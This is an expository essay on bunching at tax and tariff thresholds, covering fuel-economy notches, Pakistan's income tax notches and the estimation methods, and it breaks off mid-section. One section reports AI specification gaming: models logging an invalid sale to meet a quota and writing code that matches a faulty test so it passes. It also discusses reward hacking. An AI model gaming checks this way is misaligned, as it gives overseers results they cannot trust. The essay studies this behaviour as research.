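# Bunching at tax and tariff thresholds, and whether it could reveal specification gaming in AI systems

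## Tax and tariff categories, notches and bunching

In 1978 the US Congress enacted the Gas Guzzler Tax, which manufacturers pay on new passenger cars with poor fuel economy. The schedule in the Internal Revenue Code has twelve bands, from no tax at 22.5 miles per gallon or more to $7,700 below 12.5. A car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon owes $4,500, and a car rated at 14.4 owes $5,400. The federal rule in eCFR's *Gas Guzzler Tax* rounds ratings to the nearest tenth, so the smallest possible difference in rating here adds $900 to the tax on every car. A manufacturer that improves a car from 14.5 to 15.4 saves no tax, because the next cut comes at 15.5.

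Economists call a point like 14.5 a notch, where a small change in behaviour causes a jump in tax, duty, reward or legal treatment. At a kink, the marginal rate (the rate on the next dollar or other taxed unit) changes, but the total owed does not jump. Ordinary income tax brackets are kinks, since someone who earns a dollar more than the bracket limit pays the higher rate on that dollar only. In *Buenas notches*, Joel Slemrod (2013) estimates from his own teaching that at least half of the undergraduates who start a public finance course mistake the kinks in the US income tax for notches, and that about a quarter still do when they finish.

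The running variable is the measured quantity that determines which side of a threshold a case falls on. For the Gas Guzzler Tax it is miles per gallon; for other taxes it may be income, floor area or the value of a parcel. If people can influence the running variable and money depends on it, cases tend to pile up just on the favourable side of the threshold, which is called bunching. To judge whether a pile is unusual, researchers need some idea of how the cases would have been distributed without the threshold. Economists call this the counterfactual distribution. It can't be observed, so researchers estimate it from cases further away, where the threshold gives people little reason to move. Work on Pakistan's income tax made this procedure precise for notches. A notch should also leave a shortage of cases just past the threshold, because hardly anyone has reason to stay there, whereas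 a kink produces a pile without that shortage.

Until 2001, Britain's annual vehicle tax rose in steps with engine size. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) suggests that this may be why so many cars have engines of 1,399 cubic centimetres. That is plausible, but manufacturers might also want engines they can sell as 1.4-litre. Measuring the tax's effect therefore requires a counterfactual estimate of how many cars would have had engines of this size without it.

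Economists often measure the effect of a threshold by comparing people just on either side of it, which works only if people cannot choose their side. Slemrod's example is a Canadian social assistance programme that paid more to recipients over 30. People cannot change their age, so a difference in employment between those just under and just over 30 shows the effect of the money. People can, however, move income and fuel economy across a threshold. This invalidates the comparison, but it is the behaviour that bunching research studies.

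### Quantity notches and characteristic notches

Slemrod divides tax notches into two kinds. The first, a quantity notch, is a jump in the tax owed, T(B), as the size of the tax base, B, changes. His clearest case is the *arnona*, the Israeli municipal property tax. In one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, the rate was 40.68 shekels a square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones, and the higher rate applied to the whole flat, not only to the excess. A flat of exactly 120 square metres therefore owed 4,881.60 shekels, and any larger flat owed at least 1,682.40 shekels more. Slemrod repeats an anecdote that some people buy two adjoining flats, each under the limit, and knock down the wall between them.

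A characteristic notch is a jump in T(B,C), where C is the list of characteristics that determine whether something is taxed and at what rate. For example, a company can deduct the cost of raising money from its taxable income if it borrows the money, but not if it issues shares. Financial contracts can combine features of debt and equity, but each has to be classified as one or the other for tax purposes. The US tax system also separates employees from independent contractors, using a test with twenty factors, many of which Slemrod considers difficult or impossible to measure. Place and date can be characteristics too. The tax on a packet of cigarettes, for instance, differs across a state border.

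Customs tariffs consist mostly of characteristic notches. A tariff schedule lists thousands of product descriptions, each with a code and a rate of duty, and every import must be classified under one of them. A small change in the product, or a change in the wording of the declaration, can move it to a code with a lower rate.

The two kinds of notch do not correspond exactly to what a researcher can measure. Slemrod counts the Gas Guzzler Tax among the characteristic notches because fuel economy is a feature of the car, not an amount of something. But fuel economy is still measured on a numeric scale, so a researcher can draw a histogram of miles per gallon and look for bunching at 14.5. The tax also depends on whether a vehicle counts as a car or a truck, and no such scale runs between those categories, or between "employee" and "contractor". According to the US Environmental Protection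 Agency's *Gas Guzzler Tax* page, the tax covers only passenger cars and excludes trucks, minivans and sport utility vehicles, which few people used for private driving when Congress wrote the law.

Slemrod nonetheless expects bunching in these cases too. Over time, regulations and rulings clarify which combinations of characteristics fall on which side of the line, and people then arrange their affairs to match a safe combination. Detecting this requires other evidence, such as a product's design history or two separate records of the same shipment.

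### Why the law draws lines

If administration and enforcement cost nothing, textbook tax theory would prescribe a separate rate for each good rather than a rate for each category, and would let a person's tax depend on anything correlated with earning ability, including height. No government attempts this. Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017), in *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation*, give the practical reasons. The ideal rate on a good depends on how buyers respond to its price, which is notoriously hard to estimate. Firms also keep introducing new goods, and a law that listed goods by name would need an amendment for each one, whereas a law that names characteristics covers new goods as soon as they appear.

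Tax rules can draw very fine distinctions between goods. Ontario's sales tax exempts basic foods such as flour and applies to chocolate bars. Much confectionery falls between the two, so the rules tax "biscuits or wafers specifically packaged and marketed to compete with chocolate bars." When a government has only a few rates and assigns goods to them by their characteristics, it must tax some nearly identical goods at different rates. Gillitzer and colleagues conclude that notches of this kind are an unavoidable feature of tax systems.

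That argument seems right for categories such as food and restaurant meals, but it is much weaker for thresholds on a scale. Fuel economy is already a number, so a formula could vary the tax slightly with each tenth of a mile per gallon. Slemrod points out that the social benefit of a more efficient car does not increase in steps. Income tax does not need jumps either. Since 2004, Germany's marginal rate has risen continuously with income over part of the income range. In 2010, it rose linearly from 14 to 24 per cent between €8,004 and €13,469. A 1971 theoretical result by James Mirrlees implies that a government free to choose any income tax schedule would never put a notch in it.

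Legislatures may keep writing quantity notches because people notice them. Slemrod raises this possibility but says that in 2013 there was little evidence for it. He also makes an argument about disputes, using exam grades as an example. When exams are marked out of 100, every student has a reason to argue for one more mark, but under letter grades only students near a boundary do, and they argue harder. A notch similarly puts strong pressure on a few people and none on most others, and bunching studies examine those few.

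### Surrogate tax bases and the ordering of responses

A line also has to be drawn on something officials can observe, which is often not what the law is meant to target. Slemrod calls the observable substitute a surrogate tax base. A sales tax is meant to fall on consumption, but the purchase triggers it. Income tax is due when the pay arrives, regardless of when the work was done. Capital gains tax is due only when the owner sells, though the owner grew richer as the asset rose in value. Slemrod (2002), in *Tax Systems*, had already made the broader point that in an important sense every tax rests on a presumption, because nobody can measure the ideal base perfectly.

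The substitute lets people cut their tax bill without otherwise changing how they live, if they can move a purchase without moving the consumption, or move a sale without changing anything else. Slemrod has argued since the early 1990s that much of taxpayers' response to tax takes this form. The tax reforms of the 1980s had disappointed those who expected people to work and save a great deal more. Slemrod (1992), in *Do Taxes Matter?*, replied that besides changing the rewards for work and saving, taxes give people reasons to misreport income, retime transactions and change the legal form of a business. He concluded that the timing of transactions responds most to tax, followed by accounting and avoidance, and that real activity such as work and saving responds least.

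The main evidence came from the United States. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top marginal income tax rate from 50 per cent to 28 per cent by 1988, and the best-paid households' reported incomes rose sharply. Slemrod attributed most of the rise to timing, and particularly to income moving from corporate tax returns to personal ones, and little of it to extra work. The top rate on capital gains rose from 20 to 28 per cent at the start of 1987, and investors sold an unusually large number of assets in the last weeks of 1986.

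It is less clear how far the ordering would hold elsewhere. Slemrod wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet explained it satisfactorily, and he noticed that the most striking evidence for it came from a notch in time on a surrogate base. For example, selling shares on 31 December instead of 1 January costs the seller almost nothing and leaves the proceeds free to spend at any date, while the tax at stake is large, so almost any behaviour would look responsive under those conditions.

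He makes the same point with sales tax holidays, the short periods in which some US states exempt goods such as school clothes. Shoppers bring their purchases forward or delay them, because clothes keep. If a holiday covered lawn mowing and required the mowing to take place that week, people could not shift it as easily from the weeks before and after. It seems safer to read the ordering as a claim about how difficult each response is. Responses are large where people can easily change the surrogate without changing the thing it stands for, and this is most often true of timing.

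### Real and relabelling responses

There are two ways to get to the cheaper side of a tax or tariff threshold. A carmaker can reduce a car's weight until it reaches 14.5 miles per gallon, which is a real response because the car itself changes. An importer can instead declare the same goods under a code with a lower tariff, which changes only the description and is called a relabelling response. The two look alike in a histogram. The same ambiguity arises with deaths. Slemrod reports that US estate tax returns suggest the timing of deaths shifts slightly around changes in the tax, but adds that part of the shift may be in the date that people report.

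Many cases fall between the two. The Jerusalem family with the missing wall, for example, has done real building work and lives in one large flat, but the flat is still taxed as two small ones.

A real response also may not serve the purpose of the law. The United States once taxed arrow shafts of 18 inches or longer, and Gillitzer and colleagues report that manufacturers turned to shafts of 17.9 inches. Those arrows really were shorter, but it is hard to see what anyone gained apart from avoiding the tax. For any bunch, one would want to know whether the thing being taxed changed and whether the change did any of the good the law was meant to do, but the size of the bunch doesn't show either.

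### Specification gaming

In AI research, specification gaming means meeting the stated test or reward of a task while defeating its purpose. The phrase comes from 2020 work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, which *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) credits with cataloguing many early cases. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. In one of their eight settings, a language model records sales on the last day of the quarter. The valid sales fall short of its quota, but it can reach the quota by logging an invalid one. In another, it writes code that must pass a set of automatic checks, one of which expects a wrong answer, so only code written to match the mistake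 passes them all. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Many researchers call the same behaviour reward hacking, a term that in its narrower sense covers gaming that a system learns, or earns reward for, during training.

AI training may resemble taxation in that a stated criterion stands in for a purpose, and there is pressure to meet the criterion rather than the purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that developers cannot observe the true objective, so they train a model on a proxy reward built from human ratings, AI labels or automatic checkers. This is close to Slemrod's account of a surrogate tax base. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) connects the two subjects directly through Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a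 target. It argues that a model trained for reward in a regulated setting can come to exploit gaps in the regulations without being told to.

If the parallel with tax holds, bunching could help researchers detect gaming that they can't count directly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could count cases of gaming in the coding task because they knew which check was wrong. Tax researchers seldom have such direct evidence, so they infer manipulation from the shape of a distribution. But bunching requires a running variable and cases that can move a short way along it. Many AI tasks are scored only as pass or fail. A program that games its checks may also go straight from a poor score to a perfect one, leaving no pile just inside the pass mark. Only data from AI systems can show whether they bunch at their thresholds at all, and whether a bunch there would be a sign of gaming.

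## Pakistan's income tax: measuring a bunch and what it identifies

In the late 2000s, a self-employed person in Pakistan who reported an income of 500,000 rupees (roughly $6,000 to $8,000 at the time) owed 12,500 rupees less tax than one who reported one rupee more. Each income bracket included its upper limit and had its own average rate, which applied to the whole income, just as the higher *arnona* rate in Jerusalem applied to the whole flat. Every bracket limit was therefore a notch. The self-employed had thirteen notches, with rates from 0 to 25 per cent, and wage earners had twenty, with rates from 0 to 20 per cent.

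Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, used this schedule to develop ways to measure a bunch at a notch and to distinguish people who would not move from those who could not. Waseem's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment* (2013), contains the same study with its full tables. Kleven and Waseem had every personal income tax return filed in Pakistan for the tax years 2006 to 2009, about four million in all.

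The people who filed these returns were an unusual group. Less than 2 per cent of working-age Pakistanis were registered for income tax, mainly because the law exempted farming and set the tax-free limit above the 80th percentile of income. More than 99 per cent of filers were men, and about half were self-employed. Employers reported most wage earners' pay to the tax authority and withheld the tax. No third party reported the incomes of the self-employed, and audits were infrequent and ineffective. People who filed were probably more honest than those who hid from the tax authority.

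### The dominated region

Take an invented notch at 400,000 rupees, where the average rate rises from 5 to 7.5 per cent. Someone who earns exactly 400,000 pays 20,000 and keeps 380,000. Someone who earns 405,000 pays 30,375 and keeps 374,625, so he has earned 5,000 more and ended up with 5,375 less. Take-home pay gets back to 380,000 only at an income of about 410,811. Anyone between 400,000 and that point could earn less and keep more by moving back to the notch, and economists call this range the dominated region. If the average rate rises by Δt from t at an income of K, the width of the region is

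Δt × K / (1 − t − Δt)

which here is 0.025 × 400,000 / 0.925, or about 10,811 rupees. Pakistan's real notch at 400,000, where the rate for the self-employed rose from 7.5 to 10 per cent, had a dominated region of 11,111 rupees.

Nobody who understood the schedule and could adjust their income freely would report an income in this dominated region, however they felt about working. Anyone who does so must face some friction, such as a fixed salary, the trouble of rearranging their affairs, or not having noticed the notch. A kink has no dominated region, so the histogram can't show whether a small bunch there means that people hardly care about the tax or that they care but can't adjust their income. At a notch, the number of people left in the dominated region helps to distinguish these explanations.

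Accepting a small loss now could still be sensible, because a higher salary this year may lead to a higher one next year. This applies mostly near the top of the region, where the loss is smallest. Waseem therefore repeated the count using only the lower half of each region and found almost the same share of people.

### From a histogram to an estimate

The researcher starts by sorting the returns into narrow income bins and counting the returns in each. The next step is to mark off the stretch of incomes that the notch could have disturbed, from a lower limit L just below it to an upper limit U some way above, and to fit a smooth curve to the counts outside that stretch. For the self-employed, Kleven and Waseem used a polynomial of the fifth degree,

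ĉ(z) = β₀ + β₁z + β₂z² + β₃z³ + β₄z⁴ + β₅z⁵

where z is income and ĉ(z) is the fitted count. Continued across the marked stretch, this curve serves as the counterfactual distribution. Writing c(z) for the observed count, the excess mass B is the sum of c(z) − ĉ(z) over the bins from L up to the notch, and the missing mass M is the sum of ĉ(z) − c(z) over the bins from the notch up to U.

A researcher can place L by eye because the pile begins abruptly, but U is harder to place because the shortage above the notch fades out gradually. Kleven and Waseem chose U so that B and M would be equal, since everyone in the pile must have come from somewhere above the notch. They started with U close to the notch, where M is far smaller than B, then raised U a little at a time and refitted the curve until B and M matched.

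The share of people held back by frictions, a, is the observed number of people in the dominated region divided by the number that the curve predicts there. To continue the invented case, suppose that without the notch 200 people would have reported incomes in each 1,000 rupees of the scale around 400,000, and that the pile holds 1,800 more people than the curve predicts. That is as many people as 9,000 rupees of the scale would normally hold. The dominated region should contain about 2,160 people and actually contains 1,510, so a is 70 per cent. If only 30 per cent of people were able to move, then without frictions the notch would have drawn people from a stretch of 9,000 / 0.3, or 30,000 rupees. In general, the response without frictions is

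R = B / [h × (1 − a)]

where h is the number of people per rupee in the counterfactual distribution near the notch.

Kleven and Waseem regard this R as a lower bound. The gain from moving back to the notch shrinks with distance, so more people further up will find the move not worth the trouble. A share measured in the dominated region therefore understates the frictions further up. For an upper bound, they used the distance from the notch to U, where the observed counts rejoin the curve. This assumes that everyone who stayed between the notch and U did so because of frictions rather than because they cared too little about the tax.

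### Why a small elasticity can produce a large bunch

Economists want to turn R into an elasticity, e: the percentage by which reported income changes when the share people keep of an extra rupee changes by one per cent. Unlike R, an elasticity might carry over to other taxes. The calculation requires a model of how people weigh money against effort. In the usual one, someone who faces a single tax rate t earns n(1 − t)^e, where n is what they would earn without tax. The last person to join the bunch, who would otherwise have earned K + R, must be equally well off at the notch and at the best income above it. Setting the two equal gives

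1/(1 + r) − [e/(1 + e)] × [1/(1 + r)]^(1 + 1/e) − [1/(1 + e)] × (1 − d)^(1 + e) = 0

where r is R/K and d is Δt/(1 − t). There is no way to rearrange this for e, so a computer has to search for the value that fits. In the invented case r is 0.075 and d is about 0.026, and e comes out at about 0.07.

That is a small elasticity. If a flat 5 per cent tax rose to a flat 7.5 per cent, a person with this elasticity earning 400,000 rupees would cut their earnings by only about 740 rupees. The notch moves the last buncher by 30,000 rupees because it creates a much stronger incentive. Between 400,000 and 430,000 rupees, the tax bill rises from 20,000 to 32,250, an effective rate of about 41 per cent on the extra income. More than a third of the response would occur even if the elasticity were zero, because people who would never change their earnings for an ordinary tax change still gain by leaving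 the dominated region.

### What the returns showed

Pakistan's notches all sit at round numbers, and nearly 60 per cent of the self-employed reported incomes in whole thousands, probably because they kept poor records. Some of the bunching at 500,000 would therefore occur even without a notch there. Kleven and Waseem separately analysed the people who did not report round numbers. They also ran the estimate on everyone, using the bunching at comparable round numbers without a notch to estimate how much of the bunching at each notch came from rounding. The two approaches gave similar results.

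Waseem reports a sharp pile just below every notch and a shortage just above it. At the lowest notches, which lie close together, people may have jumped over more than one, so the estimates for the self-employed start at 200,000 rupees. These are the figures for those who did not round:

| Notch (rupees) | Rise in average rate (percentage points) | Width of dominated region (rupees) | Share of people still there | Response without frictions, lower bound (rupees) | Elasticity, lower and upper bound |
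|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.0 | 2,105 | 53% | 17,000 | 0.281 to 1.021 |
| 300,000 | 2.5 | 8,108 | 68% | 27,500 | 0.107 to 0.188 |
| 400,000 | 2.5 | 11,111 | 71% | 29,500 | 0.065 to 0.171 |
| 500,000 | 2.5 | 14,286 | 51% | 30,500 | 0.062 to 0.079 |
| 600,000 | 2.5 | 17,647 | 86% | 31,500 | 0.025 to 0.035 |

At the four notches from 300,000 upwards, the excess mass was between 1.7 and 5.5 times the height of the counterfactual distribution. This is a lot of bunching, but more than half of the people in each dominated region stayed there. A notch of this size costs someone just above it 2.5 per cent of their gross income, so for most people the frictions must have been worth at least that much. Frictions also explain most of the differences between notches, because the amount of bunching is almost the same at all four after correcting for them. The elasticities are small except at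 200,000, where the upper bound is also very imprecise.

For wage earners, the two economists used six notches between 400,000 and 950,000 rupees. The bunches were much smaller, at 0.3 to 0.8 times the height of the counterfactual distribution, partly because the notches were smaller. About 90 per cent of the wage earners in dominated regions had stayed there, which implies that their bunching would be ten times larger without frictions. The estimated elasticities were generally around 0.05 or lower. *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, an early draft of the study (Kleven and Waseem 2012), attributes most of the gap in bunching between wage earners and the self-employed to frictions. Employees often have fixed contracts and can't easily choose to earn 5,000 rupees less.

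The draft also has some evidence on whether people changed their income or only what they reported. Employers report wages directly, so wage earners can cheat mainly through deductions and other income. Bunching in employer-reported wages was about two-thirds as large as bunching in taxable income, and Kleven and Waseem interpret that part as a real change in income. They can't rule out that some employers and employees colluded. This check wasn't possible for the self-employed, who bunched more and could misreport more easily.

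People seem to have learned over time. Among the self-employed who did not round their incomes and who filed in all four years, the share with incomes in the ranges just below notches rose from 25 per cent in 2006 to 32 per cent in 2009, while the share in dominated regions fell from 4.3 to 3.6 per cent. Only about one in a thousand was in a dominated region every year. Waseem also found that some people worked out a tax bill that did not match the income on the same return, a sign of confusion. These mismatches were much more common in dominated regions (around 15 to 30 per cent of returns) than in the bunching ranges (around 5 to 10 per cent).

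Pakistan also had a notch between wage earners and the self-employed. Anyone who got at least half of their income from self-employment paid the higher self-employed rates on all of it, and everyone else paid the wage earners' rates. Unlike the twenty-factor test in the United States, this rule defined the category by a number, so taxpayers could be plotted in a histogram by their share of self-employment income. The histogram had a large excess just below 50 per cent and a shortage from there up to 87 per cent. The excess was more spread out than those at the income notches, and the estimate of its size was imprecise. The returns do not show whether people changed the work they did or moved income from one box on the form to another.

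Taxpayers also bunched unexpectedly at exactly 50 per cent, which is on the higher-tax side. They may not have known how their income divided and simply reported two equal halves. Or they may have been aiming for the lower-tax side and assumed that it included the threshold, as it did at every other notch in the system.

### What the size of a bunch can identify

All of these estimates are sensitive to small errors in the fitted curve. In the invented case, suppose the curve is right below 400,000 rupees, but the true figure above it was 180 people per 1,000 rupees instead of 200. The dominated region would then have held about 1,950 people, the 1,510 who stayed would be 78 per cent of them, and the response would be about 45,000 rupees, with an elasticity of 0.16. If the true figure was 220, the response would be about 22,000 rupees and the elasticity 0.03. Errors of 10 per cent in opposite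 directions can thus produce elasticities that differ by a factor of five.

The main result proved in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2020) is that the size of the bunch at a kink does not by itself identify the elasticity, e. Suppose the marginal rate rises from t₀ to t₁ at an income of K, and a person would earn n if there were no tax. The people who choose the kink are those with n between K/(1 − t₀)^e and K/(1 − t₁)^e. A higher elasticity widens that range and makes the bunch larger, but so does having more people with n in the range, and nobody observes n. The size of the bunch therefore gives one equation with two unknowns, the elasticity and the distribution of n.

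The rest of the income distribution does not help identify the elasticity. Blomquist and colleagues show that for any positive elasticity, some smooth distribution of preferences reproduces every observed income. In their illustration, elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 all produce the same data. Defenders of the method had argued that the choice of curve hardly matters at a small kink, because any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short enough range. The reply is that the length of the range depends on the elasticity, so a researcher would already need to know the elasticity to know that the range was short.

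The amount of bunching at a notch is no more informative. But a notch offers one extra piece of evidence. Without frictions, nobody would report an income in some range above it, and the point where incomes reappear depends on the elasticity. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2022), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, prove that this point identifies the elasticity under the usual model, whatever the distribution of preferences. But the proof requires that range to be empty, and in Pakistan between half and nine-tenths of the people in dominated regions did not move out of them.

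The critique is consistent with the Pakistani data, but it changes how the elasticities should be read. Kleven and Waseem list three assumptions: that the counterfactual distribution is smooth, that bunchers come from a continuous stretch above the notch, and that the share held back by frictions is constant near the notch. They describe only the last as strong. But many different curves are smooth, and the estimate is accurate only if the polynomial they fit is close to the true curve. Their results for non-rounders changed little when they tried polynomials of other degrees, which suggests that the choice of degree matters little for that group but can't show that the true curve was a polynomial.

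Blomquist and colleagues re-examined US tax returns from the 1960s at the kink where married couples began to owe income tax and the marginal rate rose from zero to 16 per cent. They first used Emmanuel Saez's 2010 method, which draws a straight line across the disturbed range. The estimated elasticity was 0.09 when they left out incomes within $1,000 of the kink and 0.39 when they left out those within $4,000. They then dropped the straight line and assumed only that the density of preferences stays between its values at the two ends of the range. Under that assumption, the elasticity could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.14 with the narrow range and from 0 to 1.5 with the wide one. They add that even this weaker assumption is hard to justify on economic grounds.

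Other economists have tried to find plausible assumptions that still narrow the range of possible estimates. Bertanha and colleagues limit how steeply the density of preferences can rise or fall inside the disturbed range. This limit can't be estimated from the data, so they suggest starting with the steepest slope visible elsewhere in the distribution and plotting how the bounds on the elasticity widen as the limit rises. They applied this to the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US cash benefit for low-paid workers. For self-employed married people, Saez's method gives an elasticity of 0.77. The lower bound under a cautious limit is 0.48, and a model that also uses information about each taxpayer gives 0.55. For self-employed unmarried people, the estimate hardly depends on the method.

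In *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, Goff drops the assumption that everyone has the same elasticity and instead puts bounds on the average response among the people who bunch. He assumes that, in the counterfactual distribution, the logarithm of the share of people below each income and the logarithm of the share above it both curve downwards. Researchers can often check this against a comparison distribution, such as incomes from before the threshold existed. Goff extracted the distributions from the graphs in 27 published bunching papers, and the assumption looked right by eye in nearly all of them. Formal tests rejected it in a substantial minority, though often by a small margin and mostly where the running variable was not an amount of money.

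Neither reply deals fully with frictions. Bertanha and colleagues leave them to later work, and Goff must accept wider bounds to allow for a bunch that is spread out around the threshold. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* models the frictions and estimates them from how widely the bunch spreads around a kink and how lopsided it is around a notch. Its simulations suggest that, when frictions are present, conventional methods may underestimate the elasticity and overstate how certain the estimate is.

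Goff's approach seems the most useful of these where a good comparison distribution exists, because readers can check whether the assumption holds in that distribution. But the approach still requires the comparison to remain good across the range that nobody can observe.

The claim that Pakistani taxpayers responded to the notches still holds despite these problems. It assumes only that incomes would otherwise have been spread smoothly around the bracket limits, and it would take a strange coincidence of preferences to produce a pile below every notch and a shortage above it. A 2008 reform also supports the claim. Kleven and Waseem found that bunching at the wage earners' notches disappeared after the government removed them, except for a little at 500,000, where a separate rule still excused many people below the line from filing a return.

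Bunching at a kink also shows that the elasticity is above zero, but bunching at a notch does not, because even people with an elasticity of zero would leave the dominated region. Estimating how strongly the same people would respond to a different tax requires assumptions about their preferences and the frictions they face. Setting a tax rate requires that estimate, but finding out whether people are adjusting what they report to suit a threshold does not.

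### Kinks that people take for notches

The calculations so far also assume that people know what kind of threshold they face. Slemrod's students often did not, and many older Americans seem not to either. People who claim US Social Security pensions early and keep working face an earnings test, which in 2019 withheld one dollar of benefits for every two dollars they earned above $17,640. This is a kink, because earning one dollar over the limit costs only 50 cents in benefits. The government also raises later benefits to make up for what it withholds. A 63-year-old with a pension of $1,000 a month who earned $6,000 over the limit would lose $3,000 that year but receive about $16.50 more each month after reaching the normal retirement age. For someone near the limit, this adjustment makes it better to earn slightly over the limit than slightly under it.

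Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, examined the tax records of 53 million people and found the opposite. At age 60, before the test applied to anyone, earnings showed no bunching at the limit. An excess of 1.8 per cent appeared just below the limit at age 62, and of over 4 per cent at 63 and 64, with no excess just above it. Employers reported the earnings, so people had probably changed what they earned and not only what they declared.

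The paper calls the likely explanation spotlighting, in which people assume that the marginal rate applies to everything, so that one dollar over the limit would cost them half of their benefits. It also considers several other explanations. A downward-sloping distribution would put more people just below any line than just above it, but the distribution of earnings at ages 60 and 61 sloped slightly upwards around the limit. People might have been trimming their pay slightly and overshooting, but many of those just below the limit had earned at least $30,000 above it at age 61.

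A strong dislike of losing benefits could also push people below the limit, but then the chance of working at all should change smoothly with a person's earlier earnings. If people instead believe they face a notch and can't easily adjust their hours, some who would have earned just over the limit should stop working altogether. Gelber and colleagues found a small drop in employment at that point.

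Pakistan's 2008 reform offered wage earners a schedule with kinks as an alternative to the old one with notches. Kleven and Waseem saw slight bunching below the new kinks, too small to be statistically significant, and none above. About 20 per cent of the people who would have paid less under the new schedule still calculated their tax under the old one. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* finds that individuals and firms in South African tax records appear to treat the point where tax first becomes due as a notch, though it is a kink.

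If people mistake a kink for a notch, researchers can greatly overestimate the elasticity. People respond to an imagined notch as they would to a real one, so a small elasticity is enough to produce a large bunch. A researcher who knows the threshold is a kink will apply the formula for kinks and attribute the whole bunch to people's sensitivity to the marginal rate.

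## Fuel-economy taxes: cars engineered to the right side of a line

Carmakers are much less likely than pensioners to misunderstand the threshold they face. They employ engineers to measure fuel economy, and any Gas Guzzler Tax is listed separately in the car's sticker price. To see how carmakers respond to the notches, Sallee and Slemrod obtained a list from the US Internal Revenue Service of every model that paid the tax from 1980 to 2009, with ratings to a tenth of a mile per gallon. Each model is a particular combination of engine and gearbox, so one line of cars can include several.

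The schedule has stayed the same since 1991. It has a notch at every rating ending in .5, from 12.5 to 22.5, where the tax drops. (One passage of the working paper reverses the direction, but the tax schedule in the same paper shows the lower tax at .5.) From 1991 to 2009, 150 taxed models had ratings ending in .5 and 99 had ratings ending in .4.

### Counting decimals

Because the notches repeat at every mile per gallon, a simpler test is possible here than the fitted curve used for Pakistan's income tax. Without the tax, a rating that ends in .5 should be about as common as one that ends in .4, so each of the 249 models is like a coin toss. The expected number at .5 is 249 × 0.5 = 124.5, with a standard deviation of

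√(249 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.89

The actual number is 25.5 higher than expected, or 3.2 standard deviations. The probability of getting 150 or more by chance is 0.0007.

The odds might not be exactly even, because if cars become more common as fuel economy rises, .5 will slightly outnumber .4 even without the tax. Sallee and Slemrod therefore fitted curves to the ratings, leaving out those at .4 and .5, and recalculated the expected number. It was 125.4 with a straight line and 124.8 with a fifth-degree polynomial, which hardly changes the result.

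A coin-toss test also treats every model as independent, although the same engine can appear in several models and in successive years. The pattern remained when Sallee and Slemrod dropped the repeats. They also tried a stricter test that treats each rating, rather than each model, as one observation. It still showed a lot of bunching, but the result was statistically significant only when they weighted the models by sales.

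From 1980 to 2009, 7.4 per cent of taxed models had ratings ending in .4 and 12.6 per cent had ratings ending in .5. The next two decimals were also unusually common, at 11.5 per cent for .6 and 12.1 per cent for .7. Many carmakers seem to have raised ratings slightly more than they needed to, probably because the changes available to them come in fixed sizes. A new spoiler might add two-tenths of a mile per gallon when one-tenth would be enough.

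### Late changes to a nearly finished car

A car's rating comes from driving a test vehicle on a dynamometer, which is a kind of treadmill for cars, and measuring its exhaust gases. The test has a city course and a highway course. If the results are C and H miles per gallon, the tax rating is

1 / (0.55/C + 0.45/H)

so a car that gets 16 on the city course and 24 on the highway course has a rating of 18.8.

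A car's fuel-economy rating depends largely on its engine, body shape and transmission, which carmakers choose years before production, when they know the rating only roughly. They learn which side of a notch the car is on when they test prototypes, perhaps a few months before production starts, and by then only small changes are practical. They can substitute lighter parts, reprogram the car to change gear at different speeds, use different tyres or lower-friction lubricants, or make the car slightly more aerodynamic with side skirts or smooth panels underneath. Repeating the test in the hope of a better result is less useful, because carmakers must report every valid test and the rating is the average.

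Carmakers are reluctant to discuss this practice, so Sallee and Slemrod rely on conversations with people who had worked for carmakers and with officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who confirmed that it happens. One public example is from 2009, when the US government offered money to people who replaced old cars with more efficient ones, and Nissan announced that it would alter certain models to qualify.

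Another example is the "skip shift", a device that forces the driver of a manual car to change from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Many people believe carmakers install it to reduce the Gas Guzzler Tax, and other firms sell kits that claim to disable it. A car with a working kit no longer saves the fuel, although it was taxed as a more efficient car.

### Fixed costs and popular models

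Much of the cost of a late change is fixed because the carmaker pays for the engineering and testing only once, while the tax saving applies to every car sold. A change that cost $400,000 to develop and saved $800 a car would pay for itself after 500 sales, so it would make sense for a model that sells 5,000 but not for one that sells 200. If fixed costs matter, popular models should bunch more.

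Sallee and Slemrod estimated that, among taxed models with ratings ending in .3, .4, .5 or .6, a model with ten times the sales of another was about 10 percentage points more likely to be on the lower-tax side. Ratings ending in .4 outnumbered those ending in .5 in only a few places, mostly among very expensive, high-performance cars that sold in small numbers. Fixed costs could explain this, but buyers of such cars may also care little about a few hundred dollars of tax, or even see poor fuel economy as a sign of power.

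Causation could also run the other way, since a lower tax makes a car cheaper and might raise its sales. Sallee and Slemrod reply that buyers would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to price for this to explain the gap. The correlation with sales also makes it hard to explain the bunching as an accident of measurement, because such accidents should not produce more bunching among popular cars.

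The evidence that larger tax savings lead to more bunching is weaker. Among taxed models, Sallee and Slemrod detected no effect from the size of the saving. They found a relationship only when they included the notch at 22.5 mpg, where the tax starts. That notch has a saving of $1,000 and many more cars nearby.

### Cars and trucks with nothing at stake

Ratings might end in .5 for some unknown engineering reason. The best way to check is to look for the same pattern at a placebo threshold, which is a point or group of cases with no incentive to bunch. If the incentive causes the bunching, none should appear there.

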